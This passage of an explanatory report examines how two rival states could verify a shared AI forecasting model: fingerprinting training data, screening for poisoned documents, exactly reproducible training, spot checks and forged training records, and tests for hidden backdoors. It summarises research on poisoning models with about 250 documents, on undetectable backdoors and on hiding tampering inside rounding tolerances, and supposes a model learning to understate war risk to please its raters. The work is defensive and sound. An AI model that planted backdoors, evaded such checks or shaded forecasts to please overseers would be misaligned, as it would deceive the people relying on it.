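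*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂),  *h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄),  root = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄).

The root, also 64 characters long, is the fingerprint of the whole collection. If somebody changes a comma in the court judgment, *h*₃ changes, and so do *h*₃₄ and the root. The two states would notice that their roots differ, see that *h*₁₂ still matches but *h*₃₄ does not, and find the altered judgment in two steps. With 5 billion documents, the tree has 33 levels, so finding an altered document takes at most 33 steps.

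The tree also lets a state prove that a document is in the collection without handing over the rest. To convince a journalist that the judgment is there, State A supplies the judgment, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The journalist computes *h*₃, then *h*₃₄, then the root, and compares this root with the published one. In the full collection this takes 33 extra hashes, about a kilobyte. If the engineers sort the documents by hash before they build the tree, State A can also prove that a document is absent by showing the two neighbouring hashes that its hash would fall between.

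Publishing a hash of a record shows that the record existed by the publication date. In 1995, the company Surety began printing a weekly hash in the classified pages of The New York Times, where nobody could later alter it.

Privacy law can conflict with freezing the training data. The developers of Apertus, the Swiss fully open model, honour requests to delete personal data by changing their filters, and Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* promises new weights at least twice a year for this reason. States A and B could delete a document but keep its hash. The root would stay the same and anyone could see that one item was missing, but a rerun of the training would no longer use exactly the same text.

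### What the fingerprint and the provenance entries prove

If the two roots match, both states hold the same documents, and the publication date shows that the collection existed by then. The match does not show whether the documents are true, balanced or harmless, since two identical copies of a forged report have the same hash.

Similarly, a record of origin can show where data came from, but not whether the data is accurate. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches New York's weather from a website. Cryptography can prove that a report of rain came from that site, but not that it was raining.

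Several provenance standards already exist. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a questionnaire about who assembled a dataset, how and why. Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons introduced in 2024, makes such information machine-readable and can store a hash of each file. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published standards the same year for recording a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. All three rely on people to fill in the fields honestly, and they mostly describe whole datasets or files.

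Rivals need an entry for each document that the other side can check. For a newspaper article, the entry might give the state that nominated the paper, the time and address of each state's download, the hash of the page before and after cleaning, and the version of the filters. The other state could then repeat the cleaning and see whether it got the same text.

The entry should also name any AI model that translated or rewrote the document. Developers often have AI models rephrase web pages for training, and this does not remove opinions. When Graf and colleagues had planted text rephrased this way, the process removed unnatural strings of characters but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims.

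Some useful material will stay out of the shared collection because a state will not hand it over. Federated learning can train a model on such material without moving it, because each site trains on its own data and sends only weights to a central server. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that three US nuclear weapons laboratories have trained models this way on restricted data. But those laboratories work for one government. Between rival states, the method would give up the guarantee that the shared collection is meant to provide, because State A could hold a hash of State B's documents and still not know what they contained.

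### How few documents it takes

Earlier research on planted training data usually assumed that a saboteur controlled a fixed share of the collection, such as 0.1 per cent, which is 5 million documents in the running example. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science.

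The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 planted documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much, and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

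Models of every size tested learned the behaviour from 250 planted documents, but not from 100. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the effect. For that model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. When the team adapted finished models with a smaller set of examples, the outcome again depended on the number of planted examples, even when the team raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

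This result does not show that 250 documents could rig a forecasting system. Producing gibberish is a cruder behaviour than a small, steady bias in forecasts about one strait, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours need more documents. They did not test whether the gibberish would survive the late training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour. The model in the running example is also outside the range they tested. It is more than twice the size of their largest model and is trained on 23 times as much text.

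Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that planted behaviour can survive later training on clean data and is stronger in larger models.

Planted opinions may be less durable than backdoors. Graf and colleagues added text praising one company over its competitor, amounting to 0.1 per cent of the training tokens. A 1.3-billion-parameter model then preferred the praised company 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Ordinary late training on clean examples removed most of the effect, leaving the figures at 54.0 and 51.3 per cent. The effect faded less in the smallest models. If this result holds for larger models, late training on clean examples would protect States A and B fairly well against planted praise, but much less well against a backdoor.

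A saboteur who only wants to make the model worse needs far more documents, because the damage depends on the corrupted share of the training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse a model predicts clean text as that share, ε, grows. The damage is roughly *C*ε*ᵃ*, where *C* and *a* depend on the model and the length of training. Corrupting 250 documents in 5 billion should therefore leave general quality untouched, so State B cannot take good results on ordinary tests as a sign that the collection is clean.

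### Reading a sample, screening everything and striking out sources

Suppose State A has planted 250 bad documents among the 5 billion, and State B's inspectors read a random 5 million, or one in every thousand. Each bad document has a 0.999 chance of escaping the sample, so the chance of meeting at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22.

A thousand inspectors, each reading one document a minute, would need two working weeks to get this 22 per cent chance. To raise it to 95 per cent, they would have to read about 60 million documents, which would take six months. Both figures assume that the inspectors recognise every bad document they read. If they recognised only one in five, the 22 per cent chance would fall to about 5 per cent.

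AI models can read the whole collection. Reading takes about two operations per weight per token, so a model with 8 billion parameters could read all 6 trillion tokens with about 10²³ operations, a tenth of what the training takes. At the chip prices used earlier, that would cost about $130,000. If the model flagged 80 per cent of the bad documents and wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand, the inspectors would again have about 5 million documents to read, but these would include about 200 of the 250 bad ones. A random sample of 5 million would contain, on average, only 0.25 bad documents. Even if the inspectors recognised only one in five of the bad documents flagged, they would find about 40, and could then search for others with the same phrases or from the same sources.

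These rates are invented, and a capable opponent would lower them. State A could test its documents on any screening model it could get and rewrite them until they passed. Each state should therefore screen with a model it keeps private.

Inspectors could also run targeted searches, such as reading every document about the two navies or looking for an odd phrase that appears in hundreds of supposedly unrelated places. Web pages where strangers can post deserve particular suspicion. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13 per cent of the pages in a large web crawl could contain a planted comment that gets past the standard filters. They suggest removing comments, marking down pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. Text that an independent archive captured before the two governments began to talk is safer still, because nobody could have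 written it with this system in mind.

Inspectors should probably read every late-stage training example rather than a sample, since a few hundred planted examples can matter at that stage too. A hundred inspectors could read a million examples in about a month.

If State B distrusts a source but finds nothing wrong with it, a veto lets it remove the source without proving anything or accusing anyone, much as lawyers in some countries can reject a few jurors without giving a reason. Vetoes need a limit, or State A could remove every newspaper that reports its navy's mistakes. Each side might be allowed to remove whole sources before the freeze, up to 5 per cent of the text that the other nominated. Vetoes work well against a newspaper or a ministry's website but do little about the big web archives, which contain pages by millions of authors and are too useful to give up. A saboteur would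 therefore most likely hide documents in those archives.

### Language and censorship

Screening and vetoes can remove documents, but they cannot supply reports that nobody wrote or that a censor removed. English also dominates most collections. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* cites estimates that only about 10 per cent of the data behind current models is in other languages, compared with around 40 per cent for Apertus. Even with more languages and open data, Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems, according to Ibrahim's (2025) *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*.

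Censorship affects models even within one language. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts compared two sets of word embeddings, which are tables of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. One set came from Baidu Baike, a Chinese-language encyclopedia that follows Chinese censorship rules, and the other from Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. Words such as "democracy" were closer to negative words in the Baidu Baike set, and programs built on the two sets rated the same news headlines differently.

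Missing reports may damage forecasts more than loaded words do. If both navies have ten accidents a year, State A's free press might report nine of its navy's accidents while State B's censored press reports two. A model trained on both could easily put State A's accident rate at more than four times State B's. Its forecasts would then be based on State A being the reckless party, so State B would benefit from its censorship.

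States A and B could set a minimum share for each language and meet it by training the model on the scarcer documents several times. But this would also repeat anything planted in them, and Graf and colleagues warn that a smaller language is easier to flood. Inspectors should therefore spend more time on the smaller language than its share of the collection suggests.

Foreign and exile newspapers could fill some of the gaps that censors leave, but these are the sources State B would be most likely to veto. If it did, the two states could at least publish a list of known gaps beside the fingerprint, so that testers would know where to check the finished model for bias.

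### Test questions whose answers are in the data

Before they rely on the system, States A and B will want to test it on questions whose answers they already know. If the training data contains an answer, the model may repeat it instead of forecasting, and the test will overstate the system's accuracy. For example, a news report from July could reveal whether a ceasefire held until June. An article dated March can also reveal this if the newspaper updated it later or if the saved page includes newer headlines in a sidebar.

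The provenance entries help engineers find documents that contain answers to the test questions, because they record when somebody captured a page as well as the date printed on it. Engineers can also search the collection for the names in each question. Both methods miss some documents, and a state that wanted a poor or rigged model to pass could nominate documents containing the answers. The safest test questions are about events after the freeze date, which no document in the collection can report, but the two states then have to wait for the outcomes.

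### Which model to start from

These precautions cover only the documents that the two states supply themselves. If they start with a model that someone else trained, they also inherit its training data.

Training from scratch avoids this. The chips would cost about $1.5 million, as calculated earlier, although trial runs and salaries would add a good deal to that. The engineers could use the methods that developers of fully open models publish. For example, Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released new open training code for large models in October 2026.

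The states could also continue from a fully open model and add its training documents to the agreed collection. There are three main candidates.

- Olmo comes from Ai2. The current large version, which Ai2's *Olmo 3* introduced in November 2025 and an update followed in December, has up to 32 billion parameters, close to the size in the running example. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* lists what comes with it: the full training data, the code, intermediate weights and training logs. In November 2026 Ai2 added Olmicro, five models of at most 2.7 billion parameters for studying how models learn.
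- Apertus reached version 1.5 in July 2026, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and version 2.0 is due in 2027. The larger model learned from 17 trillion tokens. Repeating its training would take nearly seven times as much computing as the running example, or about $10 million.
- Marin, an open development laboratory funded by a non-profit, released Snowball in October 2026. It has 67 billion parameters but uses only about 2 billion for each token, so repeating its main training run on 10 trillion tokens would take about a tenth of the computing in the running example. The late training is harder to follow. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, traces it through 14 models joined by 15 steps, all of which an inspector would have to check.

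Fully open models are weaker than the best open-weight ones, partly because their developers cannot use data they are not free to publish. Feuer puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size. An engineer whose company uses Apertus told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out, though version 1.5 has narrowed the gap. A Swiss agency that tested version 1.5 found it worse than commercial models at keeping its answers to what the sources support, a remaining weakness that matters for forecasting.

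Open-weight models are far closer to the leading closed models. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of them was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, and none comes with the full data recipe. Some developers publish part of their data. Nvidia, for example, publishes much but not all of the data for its Nemotron models (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). To a suspicious government, this is little better than publishing none, because the missing part could easily contain a few hundred bad documents. Later training on clean data might not remove a behaviour the model had already learned.

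Two governments that distrust each other would probably do best to train a model from scratch, using a published recipe. This would perhaps set the model back a year. They could still use the strongest models available to screen documents, because if a screening model missed something to one government's benefit, the other government's own model could still find it.

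## Showing that the model was trained on the agreed data

States A and B now hold identical copies of the training documents, and each needs to know that the model's weights came from those documents and nothing else. Both could train the model separately and compare hashes of the results, but with ordinary software the hashes will not match even if both states are honest, because two runs with the same data, code and settings usually end in slightly different weights.

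### Why honest runs differ

Computers do most training arithmetic in floating point, a format that stores only a fixed number of leading digits. Single precision, a common version, stores 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so a computer that adds 1 to 10⁸ rounds the answer back to 10⁸. As a result,

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

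The order of the additions therefore matters. Training consists largely of long sums, and a chip speeds them up by dividing each one among many small processors that work at the same time. How the sums are divided depends on the type of chip and on how many machines share the work. In some operations the processors add their results in whatever order they finish, so even two runs on one machine can produce different results.

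*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes. Some chips round once when they multiply and then add, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Random number generators from different makers produce different sequences from the same seed, and standard software changes the order of the documents when the number of chips changes.

These differences start in the last digit but grow, because every training step builds on the one before. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that training the same models on three types of NVIDIA chip produced fundamentally different models each time. Such models can be equally accurate overall but disagree on many individual answers. On the boarding question, one honestly trained copy might give 6 per cent and the other 9.

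### What it takes to repeat a run exactly

Repeating a run on the same kind of chip with the same software is the easier task. PyTorch, the most widely used training software, has a setting for this, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only one release on one platform. The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone furthest with a large model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that fixes the order of additions throughout training, "with minimal performance overhead". The larger of its two models was trained on 33 trillion tokens and has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of which are used for each token. DeepSeek wanted repeatable training mainly to find faults, but an inspector with the same chips and software would benefit too.

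Getting a bit-exact match on different kinds of chip is harder, and researchers have tried three approaches.

In a method by Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer computes with extra digits, rounds after each operation, and records which way it rounded wherever another chip might have rounded the other way. The second party copies those choices when it repeats the training. This produced identical weights on all three NVIDIA chips, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. The second party needed to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but the trainer could not tell in advance which ones, so it had to record far more. The language model's record took up about 20 megabytes for a step of 512 tokens. At that rate, training on 6 trillion tokens would produce more than 200 million gigabytes, and a 30-billion-parameter model would need more per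 token.

Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, made every machine follow the same rules instead. Their software adds numbers in one fixed order, uses one rounding convention, and computes each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. Where chips differ in what they can do, the software makes them all behave like the least capable one. The order of the documents depends only on the seed and the list of documents, not on the number of chips. The team used this software to train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. The run took 27.8 days on 48 NVIDIA chips. Anyone can repeat a step of the run on NVIDIA or Apple graphics chips or on an ordinary computer processor, and should get the same bits.

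The method made training 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software. To limit the slowdown, the team did most multiplications with 8-bit whole numbers, which left the model slightly worse at predicting text than a 16-bit version trained the same way.

*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) removes the rounding from sums. It uses a format that stores each number in about 4 bits. Products of such short numbers can often be added in a 24-digit running total without rounding, so the result is the same in any order. The software checks with little computation whether this holds for a given sum, and recomputes the sum exactly if the check is inconclusive. An 8-billion-parameter model stayed identical on NVIDIA and AMD chips for 200 training steps. On three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, exact sums made each step take 11.8 to 60.5 per cent longer for larger inputs than the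 same 4-bit training without them.

| Work | Largest model | Length of training | Where the bits match | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 1.6 trillion parameters | 33 trillion tokens | DeepSeek's own set-up | "Minimal" |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million | One pass over 1.1 million tokens | Three types of NVIDIA chip | 20 to 70 per cent |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | 400 billion tokens | NVIDIA, Apple, ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |
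| Rhyner and colleagues | 8 billion | 200 steps | NVIDIA and AMD | 11.8 to 60.5 per cent |

The running example, with 30 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, is well within the range of the first row but far beyond the other three. OPEN-1B took less than half a per cent of the computing that States A and B need. If the two states use the same chips, they can already make training bit-exact. If not, they would have to extend methods that researchers have so far shown only on smaller models or very short runs.

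### A full rerun by each side

The two states could arrange a full rerun as follows.

1. They agree on a recipe: the model's design, the code, the number format, the settings for every stage, and what happens if a machine fails. They publish its hash together with the fingerprint of the documents.
2. They draw the random seed. Each state picks a random number in secret and publishes its hash, and both then reveal their numbers. The seed is a hash of the two numbers and the fingerprint, so neither state can choose it.
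3. Each trains the model on its own machines and hashes the complete state of the run after every step.
4. They compare hashes at regular intervals. If the hashes differ, they stop and look for the cause.

At 6 million tokens a step, the run has a million steps. Srivastava and colleagues show how to find the first step at which two runs differ, using a hash tree like the one for the documents. Each comparison halves the range of steps to search, so 20 comparisons are enough. A neutral laboratory can then repeat only that step and determine which government computed it incorrectly.

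That laboratory would not need a data centre, because Donaghy and colleagues built a program that does a whole cluster's work on a single machine, one chip's share at a time. In the running example, a step takes one chip about 45 minutes at full speed, or four to five hours at OPEN-1B's slower pace. With eight chips, the laboratory could settle the dispute within an hour.

A state can easily afford the full rerun for a system meant to inform decisions about war, even if bit-exact training slows the work. The rerun costs roughly $1.5 million at the chip prices used earlier. If the slowdown were as large as it was for OPEN-1B, the cost would rise to between $8 million and $10 million, and 1,000 chips would need five to seven months instead of one. With the overhead that Rhyner and colleagues measured, the cost would stay below $2.5 million.

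If the hashes matched, State B would know that nothing undeclared went into the weights, though both copies would still have learned from any planted documents that the inspectors missed. This assurance also depends on the training software, because code that added a hidden document during training would add it on both sides, and the hashes would still match. Gensyn's library for exact arithmetic is proprietary, so a government could not simply trust it. The two states would do better to write a joint specification and have each side's engineers program it separately. Since the specification would fix every result down to the last digit, two correct programs should agree.

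Using different chips can then even be an advantage. Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose, in *Part III* of a series on tamper-resistant hardware, that rival blocs each supply a security chip built to the same specification, and that the device lock itself if the chips' outputs ever differ. If either bloc used a hidden flaw in its own chip, the other chip would expose it. Similarly, if training on State A's chips and on State B's chips produces identical weights, neither maker can have secretly altered the calculation.

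The recipe must also leave nothing to the engineers' discretion. During large training runs, engineers often skip a batch of documents or go back to an earlier point when something looks wrong. OPEN-1B restarted several times, and an automatic rule skipped five updates whenever a batch would have changed the weights too much, which happened twice in 80,957 steps. A second party can repeat such a rule exactly. If State A's engineers used their own judgment instead, they could cite supposed faults to remove documents that made State A look bad, and the removals would look like routine maintenance in the written record.

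The late stage of training needs extra care because developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes well-graded answers more likely. The model's own text becomes training data, and one different word early in an answer can lead to a different answer. Exact repetition is still possible. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a collaboration that made reinforcement learning fully reproducible by having text generation and training do their arithmetic in the same way. Nobody can rerun human ratings, but the states can record and hash them like any other document.

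### Spot checks of a training record

A full rerun is less practical when the model is much larger or when State B has few chips. By the same arithmetic, rerunning the main training of a model the size of DeepSeek's largest would cost about $13 million, not counting any slowdown from making the rerun exact. State B could instead check parts of State A's training record.

The idea comes from proof of learning, which researchers introduced in 2021 to settle who had trained a model. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit extended it to checking compliance with international rules on large training runs. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a suspicious party could test which data a model had learned from.

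State A saves a copy of the run at regular intervals, which divides the run into segments. In the running example, each copy takes about 300 gigabytes, with 60 for the weights and 240 for the running averages that the training method keeps for each weight. With 1,000 segments, the record takes 300 terabytes and fits on fifteen 20-terabyte disks. State B chooses segments at random only after State A has published the hash of every copy. For each segment, State B loads the copy from the start, trains on the declared documents in the declared order, and compares the result with the copy from the end.

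Suppose State A cheated in *c* of the 1,000 segments and State B reruns 100. Each cheated segment has a nine-in-ten chance of escaping, so the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − 0.9ᶜ.

State B's chance of catching the cheating is 65 per cent if 10 segments were cheated on, but only 10 per cent if one was. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, it would have to rerun about 260 segments in the first case and 950 in the second.

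A saboteur could plant a backdoor using only a small part of one segment. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough. At the average length in the running example, these would contain about 300,000 tokens, and each segment has 6 billion. State A would probably insert them near the end, so that later training had less time to weaken their effect. State B should therefore always rerun the last few segments and choose the rest at random. Rerunning 100 segments costs about $150,000 and rerunning all of them about $1.5 million, so for a model of this size the saving is hardly worth the risk of missing a backdoor.

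Choi and colleagues add a cheaper test that covers every segment. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just been trained on, and this effect fades as training continues. State B can measure how well the model predicts a sample of the documents that State A claims to have used in a segment, both before and after that segment. If the model was trained on them, its predictions should improve more for these documents than for documents kept out of training. Testing a 1 per cent sample costs about 1.3 per cent as much as the training itself, or $20,000 in the running example.

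The team tried this on a language model with 124 million parameters. When they falsely claimed to have used documents that they had left out, the test could distinguish a segment missing 5 per cent of its data from an honest one. It also detected records that joined two runs. But the test cannot reveal secret additions, because State B does not know which documents to try. Rerunning a segment can reveal them. The team used this method to detect the addition of 5 per cent extra text from a different source, but they warn that a modest amount of data added to a few segments could go undetected, because State B may never rerun those segments. They also say their method cannot yet find backdoors.

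### Forged records

Other researchers soon found ways to forge a proof of learning. In the simplest, a cheat who has trained a model on secret data chooses a supposedly random starting point close to the finished weights, then shows a short, innocent-looking path between the two. A cheat can also make up documents, or rearrange real ones, so that each training step moves the weights in a chosen direction. Or the cheat can fake the saved copies of the model by blending two sets of weights, and hope that the inspectors rerun other parts of the training. These forgeries were possible largely because the original scheme had to accept small differences between runs.

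A training record can be valid, in that each step does lead to the next, and still not describe the training that took place. Choi and colleagues therefore require "uniqueness": a cheater must be unable to find a second set of documents from which honest training would produce the same weights. They do not prove that their method achieves this, but they give reasons to think that finding such a set would be impractically hard.

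One defence against a forged training record is to compute the random seed from the hashes of the documents. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the documents, so altering even one comma changes both, and the forged record no longer leads to the finished weights. This does not work for reinforcement learning, because much of the data does not exist until the model generates it during training.

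The difficulty matters most when State A trains alone and hands over a record afterwards. In the running example, the two states publish the fingerprint of the documents and draw the seed before training begins, when State A has no finished weights for which it could construct a training history.

Spot checks usually require more secrecy than a full rerun between partners. If State A wants to keep its model confidential, State B's inspectors cannot take the record home. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that partial reruns would then need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say that states would still have to build such data centres.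 They also say that detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun is an unsolved problem. States A and B do not need a data centre of this kind, because they share the documents and the weights and so have nothing in the record to hide from each other.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

In principle, State A could prove that it trained the model correctly without showing State B the documents or the weights. It would commit to both by publishing their hashes, then express every multiplication and addition in the training as equations and produce a short proof that all the equations hold. State B could check this proof in a moment, without a data centre. Such a proof would suit a leading state that refused to share its model, or a neutral builder holding confidential data from both sides.

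This takes too much computation to be feasible for now. Allen and colleagues call proving training "substantially harder" than proving a single answer from a finished model, because training takes far more operations and each step depends on the last. The first system of this kind handled logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Systems that prove ordinary training steps, in which every weight changes, have since handled networks of about 10 million weights, one three-thousandth of the number in the running example. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that one of these systems, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove a single step of an image model. Srivastava and colleagues, using an earlier figure of 22 minutes, found that an auditor using their method could instead repeat the step in about six seconds.

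A faster system, *zkDL* (2023), takes just under a second to prove one training step of a 10-million-weight network on 64 examples. Using the usual estimate of six operations per weight per example, it proves roughly 4 billion operations a second, while a modern chip performs 400 trillion. Even if the method scaled perfectly, 1,000 machines at that speed would need about 8,000 years to prove the training in the running example.

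Two newer systems handle larger models by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the rest of a model unchanged. Each step takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove, and a laptop can check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second. At the slower rate, proving 10,000 steps of late training would take under four days. That is practical, but the proof would show nothing about the underlying model.

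*zkLLMPoT* handles models with about a hundred times as many parameters as the largest handled by the earlier systems it is compared with. It does so by certifying the outcome of training with a single evaluation of the saved weights, rather than certifying the training steps. This may be enough for a customer checking whether a supplier delivered the promised result, but a suspicious government also wants to know what else went into the training, which the proof doesn't show.

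States A and B have little reason to wait for better zero-knowledge proofs. The special advantage of these proofs is hiding the data and the weights, and the two states have agreed to share both. A secure enclave could sign a log of the training run with far less computation, but State B would have to trust the chip's maker.

### When the rivals use different chips

The harder problem for the United States and China is that they increasingly train on different chips, partly because of American export rules. Most American developers use NVIDIA chips, while Chinese developers are turning to Huawei's Ascend line. DeepSeek tested part of the software for its latest models on both. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how rounding changes the probabilities a model gives to the next token on three NVIDIA chips and an Ascend 910.

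Chips from different makers can add the same numbers in the same order and still get results that differ in some bits because, as Rhyner and colleagues explain, makers build different rounding into the circuits that multiply low-precision numbers. An engineer can avoid those circuits, as Donaghy and colleagues did for some operations, but AI chips get their speed from them.

If State B's rerun can't match State A's result exactly, State B must accept any result that is close enough, and State A can hide tampering within that tolerance. Suppose an honest training segment moves the weights by a distance of 1, and two honest runs on different chips typically end the segment 0.01 apart. If State B tolerates a gap of 0.01, State A can push the weights that far in a direction of its choice in every segment. State B starts each check from State A's saved copy, so it never sees a gap larger than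 0.01. Over 1,000 segments, these pushes could add up to 10 because they all point the same way, while honest rounding errors point in random directions and largely cancel, adding up to about 0.3.

These distances are invented, and ordinary training would undo part of the push. But a small change in the right weights can matter more than a large one elsewhere, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would miss a backdoor inserted through small edits to the weights. A check that allows some tolerance can therefore show that State A did roughly the training it declared, but not that it did nothing else.

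The best remedy is arithmetic that gives the same result on every chip. Whole numbers can be added in any order without changing the sum, as long as the total fits in the available bits. OPEN-1B already does most of its multiplications with whole numbers, and many AI chips can process 8-bit whole numbers at high speed. The exact sums of Rhyner and colleagues would also work on chips that support their 4-bit format. The remaining operations would still need a fixed order and a common rounding rule. Neither team tested a Chinese chip, so the two states should train a small model on both kinds of chip and compare every step before relying on either method. For a model of OPEN-1B's size, this would take each side about 32,000 chip-hours and cost about $64,000.

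The two states could also do the checking on hardware that both can get. State A might train on its fastest chips, using arithmetic that ordinary processors can reproduce, and State B could repeat selected steps on ordinary processors. These would be too slow to repeat the whole run but good enough to settle a dispute. Alternatively, a third country could host a data center with both kinds of chip. The host would have no secrets to keep, because both states would already have the documents and weights, and either state could recheck the host's work.

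If exact agreement proved too difficult, each state could keep the model it had trained from the agreed recipe, and they could publish both forecasts along with the average. If State A had rigged its model to give answers 10 points too low on one dispute, the average would fall by 5 points, and anyone who asked about that dispute would see a 10-point gap between the two models.

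## Checking the finished model for hidden slants

Even if States A and B approve every document, train the model separately and end up with identical weights, they still do not know what it will forecast. Nobody can work out from 5 billion training documents how a model will answer a question about a strait, and developers learn what their models do mostly by testing them. The weights could contain three kinds of fault.

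- A backdoor could make the boarding question come out at 8 per cent in one wording and 3 per cent in another that includes a certain phrase.
- A steady national slant, planted or accidental, affects every question on a subject. The model might always treat State B's navy as the likelier aggressor.
- The model may have learned an aim that neither government chose. Suppose officials from both states rate its answers during late training, and all of them dislike alarming forecasts. The model could learn to understate the risk of war. Both governments would find the results agreeable, so neither would complain.

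Testers can find a steady slant with ordinary questions if they ask enough of them. A backdoor is much harder to find.

### Why questions alone cannot rule out a backdoor

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. A dishonest trainer keeps a secret key that lets it get whatever answer it wants by slightly changing any input.

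Their most general result covers any classifier. It assumes only that nobody can forge digital signatures, which much of internet security also relies on. If so, a trainer can add a backdoor that no tester with a realistic amount of computing power will find by querying the model. Even a tester who could query the clean and rigged versions side by side would not find an input on which they differ, so the rigged version is just as accurate as the clean one. A tester who obtained some working triggers still could not make new ones.

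Testing fails because triggers are rare. Suppose one input in 2¹²⁸ contains a valid trigger. A machine that had tried a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding one. State A would know the key, so it would only have to get the trigger into the wording of a question or an article that the search was likely to return.

A stronger result applies even if the tester has the weights and the training data. The trainer uses the agreed data and method, and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, including lattice problems like those behind newer encryption standards. It covers two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. Nobody has proved the same for the large language models that a forecasting system would use.

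Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss remedies. Further training may not help, since some of their backdoors survive it. Adding random noise to the input works only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. A better defence is to verify the training and have the random numbers supplied by the other party or drawn jointly. States A and B do this when they draw the seed together and compare hashes after an exact rerun. State A then cannot tamper with the random numbers or edit the weights, unless the two states use different chips and have to accept small differences between their results.

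After an exact rerun, a saboteur's main remaining option is to plant documents, which offers less protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor cannot have this kind of mathematical protection if the saboteur installs it only through the answers attached to training examples. The planted examples work only if training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, and in that case a defender can use the same training to learn the trigger rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the saboteur and the defender either both succeeded or both failed.

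The defender needs the weights and as many examples of the trigger as the saboteur used. State B has the weights but would start with no examples, and Kaneko's result does not show how to notice that a backdoor exists. The result would help most after State B had caught a number of suspicious forecasts, because State B could then work out the rule behind them and search for other questions that the backdoor had affected.

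### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user can sometimes remove a backdoor from a model without knowing whether it has one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see. The paper partly answers the 2022 theorem, which two of the same researchers had also worked on.

The idea comes from older work on programs that contain errors. For example, a program may usually add correctly but be rigged to give a wrong answer for 37 + 45. The user picks a random number, such as 20, and asks for 37 + 20 and 45 − 20. The program answers 57 and 25. The user then asks for 57 + 25 and gets 82, without ever having asked the rigged question. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer.

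This works because addition follows known rules, so the answers to random questions determine the answer to the question that matters. Goldwasser and colleagues likewise prove their results only for tasks where the true answers nearly follow a simple function, such as a linear formula or a short decision tree, and they describe these results as preliminary. No known formula links the chance of a boarding to the chances of randomly chosen other events, so States A and B cannot use the method in its current form.

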